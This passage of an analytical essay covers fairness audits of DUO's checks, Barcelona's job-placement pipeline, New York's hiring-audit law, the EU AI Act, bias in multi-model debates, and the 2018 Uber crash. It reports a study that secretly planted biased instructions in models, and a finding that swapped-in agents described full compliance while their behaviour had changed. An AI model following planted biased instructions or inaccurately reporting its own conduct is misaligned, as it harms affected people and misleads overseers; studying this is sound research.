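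Random checks are much less efficient, though. DUO found misuse in 38.9% of the cases its staff selected in 2014, nearly eleven times the rate in the random sample. To find as many students misusing grants (1,240) through random checks, it would have had to check about 34,000 people, almost all of them innocent. With the roughly 3,200 checks it made, it would have found about 115. Random selection spreads unjustified visits evenly, but a government that uses it must accept either many more of them or much more undetected misuse. Auditors can estimate these numbers, but their estimates don't settle how many visits to innocent students are justified to find one case of misuse.

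DUO is working on a new system, and education minister Rianne Letschert has promised an independent review before it is introduced. In the parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Ergin* (2026), Ergin asks for an external test for proportionality and bias before DUO uses the system. Amsterdam also tested its model before launch, but the new bias appeared only in the pilot. DUO would therefore also need to keep measuring who gets investigated after the system starts, and to check enough people at random to know whom the system misses.

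## Barcelona's job placement service and New York's hiring audit law

An independent review like the one promised for DUO can examine the software alone or follow people through the whole process. Barcelona's public job placement service gave an auditor five years of records for a review of the whole process, while New York City requires employers to have their hiring tools audited. The Barcelona records show that results were unequal at individual steps but nearly equal overall, though they don't show who or what caused the inequalities. New York's law has led to few published audits, and an employer can comply fully without learning whether its own hiring is fair.

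### Seven stages, mostly unrecorded

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. For *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, Gemma Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for thirty jobs has thirty entries.

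An employer sends in a vacancy, and a single analyst handles it. The analyst translates the employer's wishes into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

| Stage | Possible source of unfairness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer submits vacancy | Requirements that favour one group | A procedure for reviewing requirements |
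| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | One person makes every later judgment | A way to compare analysts |
| 3. Analyst chooses keywords | Words associated with one group | Any record of the keywords |
| 4. Analyst searches TalentClue | Filters for sex and age; unknown ranking rules | The filters used and the platform's logic |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Suitable people left out | Any record of who was left out |
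| 6. Analyst makes shortlist | No set criteria | Reasons for each choice |
| 7. Employer interviews and hires | Bias in the final choice | Systematic data on outcomes |

For most stages, Galdón-Clavell could only describe what might go wrong. The data include each entry's status (registered, matched, shortlisted, hired or discarded), some facts about the candidate, and the vacancy's sector, salary and hours. They don't include skills or work experience, so an auditor can use them to check selection-rate parity but not equal opportunity.

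### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so their hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's. The difference is not statistically significant, but there may have been too few hires to detect a real difference. Barcelona Activa forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries to employers, which suggests at most about 2,500 hires. With 2,000 hires, the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.86 and 1.02. The source of the hiring figures is also unclear, since the agency doesn't systematically collect data on what happens to candidates after the shortlist.

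The shortlisting rates rest on far more entries.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did about as well as men in low-paid and part-time jobs, and clearly worse in the others. The mid-salary figure only just fails the four-fifths rule, since a rate of 7.56% for women would have passed. The high-salary figure only just passes, and the two should worry the agency about equally. (Men's rate in every salary band is below the 11.89% for men overall, so many vacancies must fall outside the bands, probably because nobody recorded a salary.)

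The vacancies matched to women before shortlisting also had a lower average minimum salary, €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. Women's average was lower in 15 of 20 sectors, significantly so in 12. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of the shortlist, so analysts shortlisted them at about 0.46 times men's rate. In healthcare, analysts shortlisted women at about 1.28 times men's rate.

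Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts decide who is matched with which vacancy. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because *Applied and Filtered* also refers to rising numbers of applications and to the salary of the "role applied to". If people applied for particular jobs, their preferences could explain some of the difference in matched salaries. The data also can't rule out that differences in experience explain some of the shortlisting gap.

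### What the comparison tests

The paper mainly claims that auditing the model alone would have found this system fair, while auditing the whole pipeline revealed the disparities. But its "model-only" benchmark is women's share of registrations and hires, which reflects the result of all seven stages. An audit of the model would have compared the people who met a vacancy's requirements with the profiles TalentClue returned. This was impossible in Barcelona because nobody recorded who was left out.

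The evidence instead supports the Supreme Court's earlier conclusion in *Connecticut v. Teal* that good overall results can hide an unequal step. It doesn't show whether testing TalentClue would have revealed the gap between men and women. Such a test would have been the quickest way to find the gap if TalentClue caused it, but would have missed it if TalentClue returned men and women evenly and the analysts caused it. Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the data can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Employers may also have contributed through the requirements they set.

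Pooling different kinds of vacancy also hid some of the disparities, and auditing all seven stages might not have revealed them if the vacancies were still combined. Someone auditing only the shortlist would have found the same 0.758 by separating full-time from part-time jobs.

Galdón-Clavell founded and runs Eticas.ai, a company that conducts audits of this kind. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdón-Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes a tool the company built to help employers comply with New York's law. The Barcelona paper recommends continuous monitoring, for which outside evaluation firms could provide the infrastructure and analysis. A single agency's records can't establish the paper's broader statement that gaps between totals and steps are "the rule, not the exception", and this commercial interest is another reason for caution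 about it, though it doesn't make the shortlisting figures wrong.

### The weaker findings

The most striking ratio is 0.295, for candidates registered as non-binary or "other". Analysts shortlisted about 10 of their 285 entries, compared with about 34 expected at the men's rate. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap if the entries are independent, but they may belong to a much smaller number of people who were each considered for many jobs. None of the 285 entries reached an employer, but this is almost uninformative because, at a forwarding rate of 0.5%, one would expect only one or two to do so, and none about a quarter of the time.

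People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but don't appear in the data at all. This looks more like a cut-off in the data than discrimination by analysts or employers, which would not normally stop every older person from registering. Galdón-Clavell lists a cut-off as one possible explanation. Exclusion is also possible, because analysts could filter by age.

Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men, a ratio just below 0.80. From the youngest age group to the oldest, the ratios are 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, so the only clear difference is in the oldest group, although the paper describes the gap between the sexes as widening with age.

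Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted at 0.565 times the rate of Spanish candidates, and those from outside the EU at 0.631 times. The audit has no data on language skills or recognition of foreign qualifications, and 14.5% of records lack an origin. The figures for non-EU candidates also conflict. The paper lists 242 of them but gives the share forwarded to employers as 0.077%, which would be less than one person.

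Education may explain part of the gap between women and men. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher qualifications at about 0.6 times the rate of high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level jobs. Women make up about 60% of several highly educated groups and 37% of candidates with a secondary certificate. A preference for less qualified candidates would therefore disadvantage women even if analysts treated equally educated men and women the same.

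The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which would have narrowed the gap anyway. Assuming men and women had equal numbers of entries, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. Had it stayed at 0.69, the gap would still have fallen to about 3.3 points. The lower overall rate therefore accounts for more than half of the narrowing, and the rest could reflect fairer decisions or a different mix of candidates and jobs. In either case, a 2017 audit would have been a poor guide to the service in 2022.

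### What the vendor didn't share

Neither Barcelona Activa nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching rules, the weights behind its rankings or the results of any fairness tests. The agency doesn't know whether the platform matches exact words or uses a model that measures similarity of meaning. Laws on automated decisions generally apply only to certain techniques, so an agency that doesn't know how its software works may not know which laws it has to follow.

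An auditor can measure what a vendor's product does without seeing its code. If Barcelona Activa had saved every search, the profiles it returned and all the other profiles in the database, an auditor could have calculated how often suitably qualified women and men appeared in the results. It was up to the agency to record the missing keywords, filters and reasons for shortlisting. Better records would have narrowed the possible causes considerably, even if TalentClue had shared nothing.

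*Applied and Filtered* recommends that public agencies buy such a system only if they get access to its documentation, test results and operational data. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, would add logs of system changes, incident reports and a right to independent testing. They also want contracts to state whether an agency can change vendors without losing essential data, since an agency that can't switch has little power to make other demands.

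### What New York requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

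The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a covered tool uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simplified output such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The tool is covered only if the employer uses that output as the only factor, as the factor with the most weight, or to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

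New York's law therefore covers an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each. It doesn't cover an employer that uses the same software but gives each factor a third of the weight and doesn't let the score overrule the others, although the score may lead that employer to reject mostly the same applicants.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The auditor does this for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not for age or disability. In the city's own example, the tool's users selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median.

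As with the recommender's rankings, two groups can be equal at the median but unequal at the top. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, who are 16 men and 4 women.

The law sets no minimum ratio. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad audit result, though other discrimination laws still apply. The vendor isn't responsible for the audit. Candidates may ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

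The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it, as Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). DCWP's definition of a selection rate counts people who move forward "after use" of a tool, so the rate may reflect a recruiter's judgment as well as the tool's output. But the rules don't require the auditor to follow applicants to the final hiring decision.

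### Many employers in one ratio

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if the employers hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Combining the data can hide the bias that the audit is meant to detect, as an invented example with two employers shows.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate relative to men's |
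|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Combined | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 308 of 1,000 (30.8%) | 1.18 |

Both employers fail the four-fifths rule for women, but the combined figures show women doing better than men because most of the women applied to the employer that advances more people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between combined ratios and ratios for individual positions. The city's worked example merges data from multiple employers in this way.

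New York's law probably would not have required an audit of the placement service, though the Barcelona paper suggests that the service would have passed one. DCWP's guidance excludes tools that search a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for a specific position, which is how the paper mostly describes the analysts' searches. Even if the candidates had applied, the law would cover the agency only if TalentClue used a qualifying technique and its output outweighed the analyst's other criteria.

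### Few audits, and what they contain

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. Each student spent up to half an hour per employer, about as long as a determined job seeker might spend. The study counted 18 audit reports, two of which employers supplied later, and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York, 14 had a report and 12 had a notice.

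The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They may have used no automated tool, decided that theirs wasn't covered, or put the report where nobody could find it. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. *Applied and Filtered* describes all 391 as "covered employers", even though the law may not apply to some of them.

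Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.80. This low count may reflect which audits employers publish more than how the tools perform. Auditors in a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if someone establishes that the law applied to it.

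Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. In the earlier study, 2.3% of ratios were below 0.80, but much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The city's example audit contains 23 ratios. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.80, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one.

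Some of those low ratios will be noise. The city's own example includes a low ratio of 0.789 for Native American women, based on 7 selections out of 17, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race or combinations of race and sex, where groups are often small. None came from comparing men with women overall.

Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If s of that group's a known applicants advanced and there are x unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must lie between

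s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

The city's example has 250 applicants whose group is unknown. If they all belonged to one group, women's ratio could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17, and Black women's from 0.35 to 1.50. Under the same assumption, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. This assumption is deliberately extreme. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many unknown applicants advanced, but the law doesn't require it.

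Employers may also use test data if they have too little data of their own. About 16% of the reports were based on test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Such an audit will usually find no bias, because random numbers aren't affected by race or sex, but it provides no information about the tool. Gerchick and colleagues also couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits, and could rarely tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

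### Enforcement since 2023

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations.

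All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. The sample therefore included only employers that had made some effort to comply. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it couldn't rule this out by checking only employers that had published audits.

Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to route complaints properly, use the city's technical experts and check that employers renew their audits each year. It refused to look for violations beyond those that people complain about. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

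The refusal matters more than the promises, because applicants often don't know that a tool has scored them. DLA Piper expected tougher enforcement in 2026, but it based this on the department's commitments, not on new penalties. The guidance on combining employers' data was still in place in May 2026, when *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* criticised it.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

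The European Union's AI Act also takes the AI system as its unit of assessment, and it classifies systems used in hiring as high-risk. Unlike New York, it places duties on both the company that makes the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The provider must manage the system's risks, show that it conforms to the Act before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. The deployer must have people oversee it. Public bodies and some other deployers must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

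The rights assessment comes closest to an audit of the whole process. As Ragnedda and Ruiu describe it, the deployer has to set out how it will use the system, which groups are affected, what the risks are and how people can seek redress. But a deployer can do all this without calculating selection rates. *Applied and Filtered* reports that an amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk hiring systems to 2 December 2027.

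If the Act applied to a service like Barcelona's, TalentClue would be the provider and Barcelona Activa the deployer. TalentClue would have to monitor the system, but Barcelona Activa would hold most of the data on who was searched for and shortlisted. The employer makes the final choice without using the system, so it would probably have no duties under the Act. Its hiring records are the data the audit most lacked.

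None of these assessments has to start by checking whether the system has the right goal. Ragnedda and Ruiu give the example of an American health algorithm that was meant to find patients who needed extra care but predicted their future costs instead. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underrated Black patients' needs. A better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In Barcelona, the employer makes the equivalent choice of goal when it writes the job requirements, and the agency has no set procedure for questioning them.

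## Language models that decide as a group

A lending or hiring tool can consist of several language models that discuss each case and return one answer. Developers build these groups because discussion often makes the answers more accurate. If a group's bias were the average of its members' biases, a lender could test each model once and calculate the group's bias from the results. In theory that calculation can be badly wrong, but the experiments so far show fewer clear failures than their headlines suggest, mainly because the samples are small.

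### How a debate reaches a decision

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, used a typical procedure:

1. Each model receives a written description of a person, including age, sex, education and occupation, and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.
2. The models answer and give reasons. In the "memory" format, each model sees the discussion so far before it answers. In "collective refinement", every model first writes a draft on its own and then revises it after reading the others' drafts.
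3. If all the models agree, the debate ends. If not, they hold another round, up to a maximum of five.
4. If they still disagree, which rarely happened, the last model's answer counts.

As with the comment classifiers, a joint decision can be biased even if the models never influence each other. Suppose three models vote on loans, and each satisfies equal opportunity because it wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy men and 20% of creditworthy women. If their mistakes about men are independent, the majority vote wrongly rejects 10.4% of creditworthy men. If all three wrongly reject the same creditworthy women, the vote rejects 20% of them and so violates equal opportunity.

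Discussion can also amplify a bias that the models share, because they tend to conform. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation from the physics of magnets. Let m be the share of models choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. In simplified form, the value in the next round is

tanh(c × m + b)

where b is each model's own lean towards A, and c is how strongly it follows the others, both measured relative to the randomness of its answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the models start evenly split and b is 0.1, 55% choose A after one round. With weak conformity (c = 0.5), the share settles at about 60%. With strong conformity (c = 2), it reaches 80% after three rounds and 98% after six. In a very large group the behaviour changes abruptly at c = 1, while in a group of three to ten the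 change is gradual.

Okawa's tests on 11 models mostly fitted this pattern. When the models answered with little randomness, even a weak preference could grow into near-unanimous agreement. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano choosing investments agreed on a US-heavy portfolio within a round or two. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek were less one-sided than groups of identical models. In the controlled tests, the models saw only each other's choices and not their reasons, so a full debate may work differently.

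*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) found that even a small percentage of biased models significantly shifted the opinions of the other models.

### Twenty groups and two datasets

Madigan and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic. They formed 12 groups to predict income from US data and 8 to predict credit risk from German data. They describe every group as having three members, but in their full results, three of the income groups have four or five. Their main measure of bias is the difference between a system's accuracy for men and for women. They present three income groups in detail.

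| Members | Members' gaps | Average | Joint gap, memory | Joint gap, collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The group in the top row has a larger gap than any of its members, and the group below it has a smaller gap than any of its own. Of the 21 joint results on the income data, 12 had an accuracy gap within their members' range, 3 had a larger gap than every member, and 6 had a smaller one.

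Madigan and colleagues also calculated the percentage change from each member's gap to the joint gap. On the income data, the median change was a reduction for five of the six measures, including 3% for the accuracy gap and 12% for the gap in false positive rates. The gap in precision, here the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners, had a median increase of 6%. But some increases were much larger, reaching 129% for accuracy and 921% for precision at the 99th percentile.

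The paper calls the typical reductions modest, but the median gap for equal opportunity among high earners fell by 80%. In 15 of the 21 results, the median gap was smaller for the group than for any of its members.

The summary for the credit data wrongly gives 414% as the 99th percentile of the rise in the precision gap. Based on the gaps listed in the full results, the rise cannot exceed 48%.

### What 488 people can show

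The income test used 488 people, and Madigan and colleagues published no margins of error or repeat runs. If about two-thirds of the people were men, as in the full dataset, the sample had roughly 326 men and 162 women. If a system is right about 77% of the men and 88% of the women, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 326 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.035

A gap therefore has to be about 0.07 before we can confidently distinguish it from zero. All 21 joint gaps are large enough, and so are the gaps of every model except GPT-4o mini, one of the ten, whose gap is 0.052. This is fairly good evidence that these systems are more accurate for one sex.

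The evidence that debate changed the gap is much weaker. A rise from 0.109 to 0.133 is equivalent to a different result for about four women or eight men. Testing a group and its members on the same people makes the comparison more precise, because the difference depends only on people whom one gets right and the other gets wrong. If that happens for 5% of people, the standard error of the change in the gap is about 0.02. No joint accuracy gap was outside its members' range by more than 0.021, or about one standard error. Some groups differed clearly from one unusual member, but averaging could also produce that. For example, the group in the bottom row of the table had half of Grok 4's gap under the memory format.

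The tenfold increase that Madigan and colleagues highlight is an extreme case of the same problem. Grok 4's precision gap was 0.023 alone and 0.256 in a group with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rise of 0.233 is ten times the original gap mostly because the original was close to zero. If Grok's gap had been 0.100, the same final gap would have been a rise of 156%. Claude alone had a gap of 0.277, larger than the group's. Even if the group's gap had been exactly the average of its members' gaps, 0.151, the rise would have been more than five times Grok's original gap.

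The starting value is also very uncertain. Only about 11% of women in the full dataset earn over $50,000, so the sample probably includes about 18 such women. If a model predicts that about 18 women are high earners, the standard error of the precision gap is around 0.12, five times Grok's gap. The encouraging results on equal opportunity depend on the same few women.

On the credit data, which covered 763 people, all 16 joint accuracy gaps were 0.061 or less, and chance could explain any one of them. In one group, GPT-4o mini's gap was 0.006 and the joint gap was 0.044, more than seven times as large, though neither is clearly different from zero.

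Madigan and colleagues conclude that lenders must test a group as a whole and can't rely on tests of its members. The voting example is enough to justify this advice. But their data neither establish nor rule out that debate creates bias beyond what the members already had. With a standard error of 0.02, the test would often have missed a real change of 0.04.

### Planted biases in three pipelines

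Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a bias and measured how much of it reached the final decision. The task was to predict which Portuguese secondary school students would fail a course. They secretly instructed some of the models to favour female students, or male ones, in borderline cases. They compared three pipelines:

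- One model makes the prediction.
- An explanation model summarises patterns in the data, and a prediction model uses the summary.
- A conventional statistical model also makes a prediction. If it agrees with the prediction model, its answer stands. If they disagree, a judge model decides.

Their measure adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the instruction lowers women's predicted failure rate from 40% to 30% and raises men's from 40% to 45%, the shift is 0.15.

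The statistical model suppressed most of the bias when only the prediction model was biased. On the maths data, with instructions to favour women, the average shift across five language models was 74% smaller than in the two-model pipeline. When all three roles had the biased instruction, much more of the bias remained.

| Language model in all three roles | Sum of the shifts with one role biased at a time | Shift with all three biased |
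|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Wu and colleagues report that the joint bias can exceed the sum of the separate biases. On their dataset of maths students, this is clearly true only of Gemini 3. The difference for GPT-5.4 was within the margin of error, and the joint bias of the other three models was smaller than the sum. On a second dataset, of students in a Portuguese language course, Gemini 3's excess was within the margin of error too. Both test sets were small, with about 79 students in maths and 130 in Portuguese.

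Gemini 3's result makes sense because the judge decides the cases where the prediction model and the statistical model disagree. Bias in the prediction model sends more cases to the judge, and bias in the judge makes it side with the favoured group more often, so the two effects multiply. Suppose an unbiased prediction model disagrees with the statistical model in 5% of cases, and a biased one in 30%. An unbiased judge sides with the favoured group in 20% of disagreements, and a biased judge in 80%. The judge then favours that group in 1% of all cases if neither model is biased, 6% if only the prediction model is, 4% if only the judge is, and 24% if both are.

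### Bargaining over hospital beds

Debate might also make a biased model fairer. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had two models negotiate for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight invented patients. One model drew on philosophical texts for one of six ethical frameworks. Its opponent either had no special instructions or was told to favour patients who were white, male, young or rich. They ran each pairing on 50 sets of patients, for a total of 600 debates.

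One measure is the share of the worst-off patient's needs that are met, where any amount of a resource counts as meeting the need. When the ethical model followed John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off, its final proposal scored 0.668 against the neutral opponent and 0.593 against the biased one. The biased opponent's proposal scored only 0.061, but it scored 0.503 when the ethical model instead gave extra weight to disadvantaged patients. The ethical model's arguments therefore do seem to affect the biased model's proposal.

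Chaki and colleagues conclude that a joint allocation can be fairer than anything either model would have proposed alone. But their main results cover each model's own final proposal, not a joint one, and leave out how the biased model scores without a debate. In the one debate they print in full, the score for the worst-off patient under the ethical model's proposal fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Both final proposals also handed out more of one drug than the hospital had. The study shows that models influence each other, but it is weak evidence that debate produces fair allocations.

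### Newer tests with matched cases

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of Madigan and colleagues' tests with the strongest current models. The closest study is *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), which used five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers took 120 real emergency-department cases and changed only the patient's stated race. Teams of five copies of the same model then chose how urgently to treat each patient, on a five-level scale.

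Matched cases avoid much of the sampling problem in the income test because each patient is compared with an otherwise identical one. In all 20 combinations of model and discussion structure, the team treated Black patients as more urgent on average than white patients. The gaps were small, from 0.019 to 0.069 of an urgency level. The largest gap would arise if about 7 in 100 patients moved up one level when described as Black.

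The joint gap was larger than the members' initial gap in 12 combinations, equal in 1 and smaller in 7. None of these changes exceeded about 0.03 of a level, and the study gives no margins of error for them. The study is therefore good evidence that discussion doesn't remove a shared bias, but only weak evidence that discussion amplifies one. No structure was reliably safer, since the structure with the largest gap differed from model to model.

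Neither telling the team to be fair at the final step nor removing race from the information used at that step changed the gap much. Asking every model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from all the models' information would eliminate the gap in this test because the cases differ only in race, but real files contain other clues to a patient's race.

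Using different models in a group may not solve the problem either. Okawa found that mixing models weakened biased agreement, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which diversity alone did not prevent amplification.

### People who decide with a group of models

Most of these experiments leave out the person who would approve a loan or treat a patient. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles language models play in human decisions, describes group dynamics in such decisions as underexplored. The closest experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), had 138 groups of three people choose the best job candidate when each person held some information the others lacked. With help from a language model, the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%. But the experiment tested one model helping several people,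 and it measured whether groups found the best candidate, which is different from whether they treated applicants equally.

A loan officer who sees three models agree may treat this as three separate opinions. If the models debated first, their agreement could be closer to one opinion, as with interviewers who share a bias. Showing officers the models' answers from before the debate might help them judge how much weight to give the agreement.

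### When one member changes

A fairness test of a group applies only to the models, instructions and discussion format tested. Ten models can form 120 different groups of three, and updating one model changes 36 of them. The lender may not notice the update. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's release of a new version doesn't count as a change in the customer's own procedures, and proposes suspending the affected system until it passes its tests again.

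Replacing a model can change decisions even if everything else stays the same. Kang and Hsu (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, swapped the model behind an agent while keeping its instructions and memory. Across 5,760 runs in 12 regulated fields, some but not all replacements changed the agent's behaviour significantly. The models' self-reports did not reveal the difference, because every one described full compliance with the rules.

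Replacing a model with a better one isn't necessarily safe. *MuninAI* (2026) cites tests in which a more advanced model made several specialised agents perform worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial in which a function written by a single model passed every test one day and failed one the next.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases, including tests for bias, and rerunning it whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. For a group, the lender has to rerun the whole debate, because a new member can change the answers of the others. It should save every model's first answer, each later round and the final decision, so that it can tell whether a new gap came from the new member or from the discussion. Several runs of the old group would show how much results vary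 without any update. (Bias tests won't detect every joint failure, such as AI agents that are safe alone and unsafe together.)

The set also has to be much larger than 488 people. Suppose that for 5% of people, one of the old and new groups of models is right and the other is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.02 in the accuracy gap, the lender would need about 2,000 men and 2,000 women. That means about 16,000 model calls per run at the rate in Madigan and colleagues' income tests. A test with matched cases would need fewer people to detect a direct response to stated sex or race, but it can't show whether the group of models is less accurate for women whose real circumstances differ from men's.

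## The 2018 Uber test-car crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had several safeguards against such a crash, but it had switched one off, and most of the others worked only if the operator was watching the road.

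### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
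| 2.6 | 45 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | She is a bicycle in the car's path, and there is no longer room to steer around her; a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently |
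| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before then only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

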